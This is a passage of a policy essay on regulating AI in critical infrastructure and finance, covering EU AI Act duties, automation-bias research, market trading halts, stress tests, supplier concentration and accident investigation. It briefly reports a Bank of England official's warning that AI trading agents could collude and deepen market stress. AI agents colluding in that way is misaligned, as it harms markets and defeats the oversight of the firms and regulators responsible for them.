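The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. It defines these as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it, ten if it may have caused a death, and two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

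The word "indirectly" should cover a failure that reaches people through another company's system. But "irreversible" excludes many failures. Spain's transmission grid was working again within 16 hours of the blackout, so a similar event might count only if it also killed someone or did serious damage.

The Commission's draft guidance on reporting would have companies use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights if their sector has equivalent reporting rules, such as those under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. They would report a blackout under the sector's own rules, so the authority responsible for AI might never hear of it. A provider must also know of a likely causal link between its system and the harm before it has to report. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout could not explain most of the later disconnections, and a software supplier with no access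 to the systems connected to its customers' own would find it even harder to identify a cause.

**Impact assessment.** Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They must list the groups of people the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. The article exempts critical infrastructure, so the operator of an AI system for the water supply has no duty under the Act to make such a list.

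The 2022 directive on critical entities limits the harm from this exemption because it already requires a broader risk assessment. Designated operators must consider how far other sectors depend on their service and how far they depend on other sectors. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring anyone to map how companies depend on one another, though the directive does not mention AI and excludes digital infrastructure. If the draft guidelines are right that only designated operators can have high-risk infrastructure AI, most such systems will be covered by both the provider's risk assessment under Article 9 and the operator's under the directive. But neither law requires the provider and the operator to combine their results.

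The draft guidelines also treat several linked AI systems, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if their joint output shapes a decision. This could cover companies that deliberately connect their controllers. It would not easily cover companies whose systems affect one another only through a price or a shared power line, because those systems have no common purpose.

### Whether a human supervisor catches automated errors

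Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

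In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. They noticed nearly all of the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task. A good supervisor can therefore start to miss failures just because the machine has been dependable and there is other work to do, as is the case in most control rooms.

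In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students complete a simulated flight with or without a computer aid. They report that students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of certain events. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when it failed to flag them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

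Despite these figures, a person with a reliable enough aid can miss fewer events than a person alone. Suppose 1,000 dangerous events occur and supervisors respond to every alarm. A person without an aid misses 30. If the aid misses ten events and the supervisor catches 59 per cent of those, only about four get through. If the aid misses 100, about 41 get through. In this example, the aid makes things worse once it misses more than about 7 per cent of events.

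The figures show that a safety calculation can't treat the two as independent. An engineer who assumed the supervisor would stay 97 per cent alert would expect 0.3 events out of the 1,000 to get through, instead of four.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82 per cent when the suggestion was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

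A second supervisor may not help either. In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that pairs made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems when the aid gave no alert. The awareness that Article 14 requires is therefore a partial remedy at best. In a separate study by the same group, holding people accountable for their overall accuracy reduced errors.

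Most of this evidence comes from simulators and clinics, and researchers have rarely tested supervisors of learned controllers in working plants. Supervisors can also wrongly distrust a controller that is working well. The operators at Yokkaichi wanted to stop one because it moved the valves in unfamiliar ways.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that Article 15 separately requires robustness, which can include backups, so Article 14 does not rely on vigilance alone. The Act also allows fully automatic operation. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend matching the kind of oversight to the task. In their scheme, machines act alone on tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing loads within milliseconds. People supervise steady operation, approve high-consequence actions such as restoring service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. The scheme is sensible, but they present it as a conceptual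 argument and did not test it.

Oversight also works poorly across company boundaries. A supervisor monitors only one company's systems, and a halt that is safe for that company may be dangerous for others. A robotaxi that stops in the road may keep its passengers safe but endanger a patient in an ambulance behind it. Since the Act protects everyone's health and safety, a court could interpret "safe" to include people outside the company's system. The supervisor would still need information about those people, and Article 14 does not require anyone to provide it.

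### Montana's act and the joint guidance

Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly limits when state and local bodies may restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The act's one requirement for infrastructure operators is that a company using an AI system to control all or part of a critical facility must write a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the American standards institute. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts.

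The act requires a policy only after deployment, so an operator can connect the AI system before writing one. It does not specify the policy's contents, require tests or incident reports, or make the operator show the policy to neighbouring companies. Yet its reference to NIST's framework makes its scope unexpectedly wide on paper, because the framework includes damage to interconnected systems and supply chains among the harms to consider. An operator that took those harms seriously could do more about downstream effects than the EU's Article 9 requires, but a short policy covering only the operator's own plant would probably still comply.

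The case for a law as light as Montana's is that operators know their plants better than legislators do, and that a small rural water company can't afford the compliance staff that European rules would require. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with American officials and companies, found that gaps in money and expertise between operators strongly affect how well they can manage AI risks. But participants also wanted clarity about what counts as an AI incident and where to report it, which Montana's act doesn't provide.

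The joint guidance of December 2025 is more specific about engineering. In it, the agencies ask operators to understand how AI can fail, to use it only where it has a clear benefit over simpler tools, to test it before connecting it to live equipment, and to keep people responsible for safety. Operators should also be able to bypass a failing AI system and keep the plant running. The agencies advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial control systems. This limit is clearer than any in the AI Act, which does not rule out any type of model for infrastructure.

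Operators don't have to follow this guidance, though insurers or customers could write it into contracts, and a court could use it to judge whether an operator had been careful. It also mostly covers the operator's own plant and suppliers. The recommendations in NERC's highest-level alert were voluntary too, but grid companies had to report what they had done. California's new rules, by contrast, make robotaxi companies answer to the emergency services that their cars can obstruct.

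## What regulators could require next

Most current duties cover only a single operator's system. Seven further measures could extend beyond it, and financial and aviation regulators have already tried some of them.

| Measure | Who would have to do what |
|---|---|
| Automatic halts | Regulators set triggers; operators install controls that stop a system when it reaches one |
| Limits on speed and size | Operators cap how much an automated system can change at once |
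| Joint stress tests | A regulator puts several operators through the same severe scenario together |
| Proof of fallback capacity | Operators show that their fallback still works when every unit needs it at once |
| Limits on shared suppliers | Regulators find out who depends on which model, then cap that dependence or supervise the supplier |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Operators report failures and close calls; a central body shares them without names |
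| Independent inquiry | A permanent body investigates serious accidents and publishes the causes |

### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets have the longest record with automatic halts. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

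This rule is dangerous when other automated traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, as they did that afternoon. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm sells 900 a minute and needs 83 minutes to finish. If fast traders raise the volume to 50,000 without bringing in any long-term buyers, the algorithm sells 4,500 a minute and finishes in 17 minutes. The real sale took about 20 minutes.

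The contracts fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price steadied. But the disorder had already spread to individual shares. Some traded for a penny or less and others for $100,000, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades (Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*).

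People decided to sell and chose the algorithm's settings, and ordinary automation carried out the sales. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's concern that five seconds might be too short after major news. A single event also can't rule out that the price would have recovered without the pause.

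### The halts of 24 August 2015

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares in June 2010. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which works as follows:

1. The system calculates a share's average price over the last five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that price, typically 5 per cent either side for large companies and twice as wide just after the market opens.
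3. Nobody can trade outside the band.
4. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.
5. The exchange then reopens trading, usually with an auction.

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy set off heavy selling when American markets opened. The bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products (InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

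Traders price such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. But on volatile days the New York Stock Exchange opened trading in many shares partly by hand. An SEC staff note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that by 9:35 am, five minutes after the market opened, trading had begun in only 38 per cent of the exchange's S&P 500 companies. Traders therefore had to guess what many funds were worth.

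The rules for reopening made this worse. ICI, the fund industry's association, argued that the halts had worked but that exchanges had not coordinated how they restarted trading. One exchange limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction. Suppose a fund worth $100 has fallen to $70, and each auction can raise the price by at most 10 per cent. The fund reopens at $77, buyers immediately push the price to the top of its band, and trading halts again. The price needs four auctions, and about 20 minutes of halts, to get back to $100. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60 per cent of the day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows, which the auction limit helps explain.

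Trading in one fund halted 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). It also compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two followed the futures price fairly closely. The third halted twice, and in the time between those halts, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size. Whenever a fund halted, trading in its options also stopped, and some investors would have used those options to protect themselves.

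A separate safeguard, meant to pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent, did not trigger. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8 per cent, but the safeguard worked as specified, because the official index fell only 5.2 per cent. The index probably understated the fall because it used Friday's closing prices, by then three days old, for shares that had not yet opened.

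It is unclear how much of the disorder the halts caused. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace them to a surge in trading and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers, so the halts were partly a result of the disorder. Financial Advisor notes that the rules prevented mass trade cancellations like those of 2010, though they may have slowed the recovery.

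Exchanges later aligned their procedures, and in July 2016 they changed how they set a share's first reference price of the day. The change led to fewer halts for shares with no opening trade. But the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that these shares then had more long periods in which the best available offer was outside the band, so nobody could accept it. The market-wide pause took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

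The lesson for other industries is to require a tested way of restarting along with any halt. Stopping is also much safer in a market than elsewhere. A five-minute trading halt does little physical damage, but a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. Because a halt can move the problem elsewhere, regulators can require each system to stop in a state that lets the systems around it keep working, such as a car parked at the kerb.

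### Limits on the speed and size of changes

A cap on the speed or size of a system's actions takes effect before a halt becomes necessary. If the selling algorithm of 2010 had been limited to 1,000 contracts a minute, the order would have taken at least 75 minutes, however fast other traders were. Staged software releases work on the same principle. In RAND's simulation of an electricity market, the damage came from AI players that could make very large moves, which may be another reason for caps.

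The main objection is that emergencies sometimes require large, fast changes. A grid short of generation must disconnect customers within seconds, and a company under attack can't wait a week to install a security fix. A rule could exempt protective actions that the operator has already tested, although protective actions can also make a failure worse, as the relays in Spain did.

Individual caps also don't limit the combined effect of many small changes, such as home chargers all starting at the same cheap hour. A regulator would have to limit the total effect, for example by making suppliers stagger the start times.

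### Stress tests across several operators

A firm that tests only itself has to assume what other firms will do. In the Bank of England's first system-wide exercise, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect and asked them to respond again. Some investors were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) covers a second exercise, on private markets.

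Other industries have similar hidden assumptions. Suppose three neighbouring grid operators each plan to import 1,000 MW from the other two in a heatwave. Each plan passes when tested alone, but if the heatwave covers all three regions, no operator has power to sell. A joint test would quickly reveal this problem.

A parliamentary committee asked the Bank of England to run stress tests specifically on AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) agreed that such tests were valuable. She said the Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios and working to add them to its cyber and operational tests.

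A stress test covers only the scenarios its designers think of, and before April 2025 few would have chosen a blackout caused by excess voltage. But a test can start with a loss, so that its designers don't have to foresee the cause. Before July 2024, for example, grid operators in Virginia could have rehearsed the sudden loss of 1,500 MW of data-centre demand without predicting which line would fail. Firms also worry that their answers would reveal their plans to competitors. A regulator can prevent this by collecting the answers itself and publishing only totals.

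### How AI traders might behave together

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named AI in financial markets as one of its four areas of concern about AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports results from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used AI agents to support human decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, and 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control.

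In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents reacted the same way to the same trigger, they could deepen a market fall. She raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In November, another member of the committee, Jonathan Hall, warned that trading agents could also collude and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

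To study this, the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements launched a simulated market in June 2026. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare them with traders that follow simple rules, look for what makes the agents act alike, and test ways to prevent it.

Earlier laboratory evidence is partly reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes language models repeating classic experiments on herding among investors. The models relied more on their own information than people do and followed the crowd less. However, when explicitly told to maximise profit, they could be led to herd if other traders' choices carried useful information. The experiments also provide little evidence about common causes. Thousands of copies of one model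 could all sell on the same news without any of them copying another.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a report on monitoring AI adoption in October 2025 and consulted on sound practices in June 2026. Its 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Each institution can carry out all of these on its own, so they are unlikely to prevent 50 well-run institutions from selling at once.

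### Proof that the fallback can carry everyone at once

A fallback that works for one car or one bank can fail when all of them need it at once. This happened in San Francisco when robotaxis sent requests faster than remote workers could handle them. A regulator could require an operator to prove that it has enough capacity before it expands. For example, suppose 70 workers each take two minutes per request, and each car drives for five minutes between requests. To keep the average response time to three minutes or less, the earlier queue formula gives a limit of about 280 cars.

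The rule can set the required result and let operators choose the method. This responds to their objection that they would be paying for staff and equipment that sit idle almost every day. If better software lets each car drive for 25 minutes between requests, the same 70 workers can support about 980 cars. The company can check this without a blackout by having every car send a dummy request on a quiet night.

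Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from empty machines. She also cites Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme as an example of one bank being able to provide another's basic services. Such arrangements spread the cost of a fallback, but a bank under strain may have to serve another bank's customers.

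### Limits on dependence on one model or supplier

Suppose 20 water companies use the same AI supplier, whose system fails on one day in 1,000. All 20 lose the system together about once every three years. If the companies are split equally among four equally reliable suppliers, some supplier fails about every eight months, but only five companies are affected each time. Each company still has the same number of failures on average. Using four suppliers is better if the region can cope with five failures at once but not with 20.

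The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. Britain already has rules for supervising "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. Regulators finished these rules in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The parliamentary committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. Designation subjects a supplier to supervision but does not limit how many firms can use it.

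The strongest objection to a limit is that it could force some operators to use a worse model. Different brands may also fail together because they can share training data or a cloud provider. This may have been true of the weather models that made errors on the same events. Thapa and colleagues recommend listing every component an AI system depends on, including its data, model, cloud provider and updates. A regulator could start with those lists and require a different source only for the fallback, so that operators could keep the best model for everyday use.

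### Sharing incidents and near misses

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The reports show what can go wrong, but because they are voluntary, they don't show how often it does.

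AI has no equivalent that covers critical infrastructure as a whole. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news articles. Its entry *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026) describes the Bank's precautions and records no actual harm. A monitor based on news articles can include a regulator's concerns but omit a near miss that no journalist heard about.

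Companies fear that reports will help attackers, rivals and lawyers. Aviation reporting systems address this by keeping reports confidential and limiting penalties. This suits near misses well but accidents less so, because people who have been harmed have a stronger claim to know what happened. Regulators might also receive more reports than they can read, so they would do better to start with a few types of event, such as an AI controller unexpectedly handing over to its fallback.

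### An independent body to investigate accidents

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the aviation regulator as well as airlines and manufacturers. It publishes probable causes and makes recommendations, and the department must answer each recommendation within 90 days. Courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages.

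The NTSB has already investigated a fatal AI failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The board found that the software could not consistently classify her, partly because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight, which an inquiry meant only to find someone to prosecute could have overlooked.

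The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout was temporary, and some plant owners had no fault recordings to give it. A permanent body could insist that plants have suitable recorders before the next accident.

Independent investigators can find a danger quickly and still be unable to ground a fleet, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a conventional automated system relying on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose of a Lion Air jet down until it crashed. Within a month, Indonesian investigators had published data showing the repeated commands, and American regulators had already told pilots how to respond. But other 737 MAXs kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

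Flying has become far safer since independent inquiry began, though better engines, radar and training also helped. Sceptics add that plane crashes are rare and leave wreckage, while AI failures are numerous and spread across industries that have their own investigators. Those investigators could call on a small team of AI specialists, which would avoid much of the duplication. The team could choose a few cases a year, including near misses involving more than one company.

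### Matching human oversight to the sector

Several of these measures depend on people stepping in, but Breeden considers it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an AI agent takes. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of oversight: "out of the loop" (the machine acts alone), "on the loop" (a person supervises), "in the loop" (a person approves each action) and "in command" (a person sets the goals and limits).

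They choose a mode for each task based on its complexity, the consequences of an error, how fast someone must respond, how much information a person can handle, and legal and ethical requirements. They then apply the scheme to robots and vehicles in different sectors, taking into account what is most likely to go wrong in each.

| Sector | Routine work | Emergencies or serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
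| Energy inspection | On or in the loop | In command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command |
| Water and digital networks | On the loop | In the loop |
| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic or ethical decisions |
| Food and farming | On the loop | In the loop |
| Space and other harsh environments | Out of or on the loop | In command of the mission |

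Health care gets the strictest routine mode because a mistake can kill a patient. A distant spacecraft gets one of the loosest because signals take too long for a person to approve each move. The energy entry covers only inspection robots.

The scheme has a practical weakness in transport. It calls for more human approval in an emergency, when the most vehicles need help and people are under the most strain. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair judgement, and they call for exercises and training. A regulator that adopted their modes would also need to require proof of fallback capacity, to show that there are enough people to run them.

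### Better prediction or faster containment

Regulators with limited money must decide whether to put more pressure on operators to foresee harmful effects or to stop and repair them quickly. Darius and colleagues favour working through scenarios in which AI systems interact, so that people can find remedies in advance. Anna Corsaro, a security analyst, argues in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* that operators are adopting AI faster than they can understand it. She warns that hidden dependencies become much more expensive to correct once AI is part of daily operations.

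Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that perfect control of AI is impossible, so infrastructure should limit the damage when AI fails and recover quickly. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly think connected systems will always produce surprises. Thapa and colleagues would judge a system partly by how long it takes to contain a failure after detecting it. They recommend limiting AI's permissions, isolating it from other systems, and keeping a way to reverse its changes.

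Whether prediction or faster containment is the better investment depends on how fast the harm spreads. Suppose a faulty update reaches one site and the number of affected sites doubles every ten minutes. Containing it after an hour leaves 64 sites affected, and containing it after half an hour leaves eight. Halving the chance of a faulty update would only halve the expected damage, so faster containment is worth more here. Prediction matters more when harm spreads too fast for people to contain, as when the Iberian grid collapsed within 32 seconds of the first large disconnection. It also matters more when harm is slow to appear and hard to undo, as with a depleted water source.

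Containment needs some prediction, because someone has to decide what triggers it. The market-wide pause of 2015 relied on an out-of-date index, and Spain's defence plans were designed for a shortage of generation when the danger was excess voltage. A sensible approach would be to use prediction to choose the triggers and limits, then spend most of the remaining effort rehearsing what happens after they fail.

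### The case against new duties

Regulators have good reason to write duties for a function, whatever technology performs it, as NERC's draft standards for data centres already do. People and ordinary automation caused most of the cascades described so far, and nobody has attributed the Iberian blackout, the flash crash or the disconnections in Virginia to decisions by a learned model. A law that burdens only AI could also keep a more dangerous arrangement in place if AI sometimes makes better decisions than the people it replaces, as Hansen and Lee's herding experiments suggest it might.

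Delay can also lead to deaths and injuries. Suppose a driverless taxi service would prevent 20 serious injuries a year in a city, and a new test holds it back for two years. The delay would result in 40 more injuries. If the test goes on to prevent an average of five a year in rare emergencies, it would take eight years to make up for them. A phased start would reduce this harm. If a quarter of the fleet operated during the test, the delay would result in 30 more injuries, which would take six years to make up for.

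Safeguards also create new links between systems. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) discusses how one exchange's rule for slowing its own trading may have sent orders to other exchanges that were less able to handle them. In Virginia, the controls for restoring a power line set off the counters that protected the data centres. A single switch that could stop every AI trader would be an attractive target for attackers, and a false alarm would stop the whole market. The cost of complying with new rules could also drive small suppliers out of business, leaving operators more dependent on the few that remain.

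These objections are strongest against halts, caps and limits on suppliers, all of which change how a system runs. A regulator could reasonably demand evidence from joint tests before imposing these measures, and withdraw any that made matters worse. The objections are much weaker against near-miss reports and independent inquiries, which take money and staff time but don't delay a deployment or add a control to the network.
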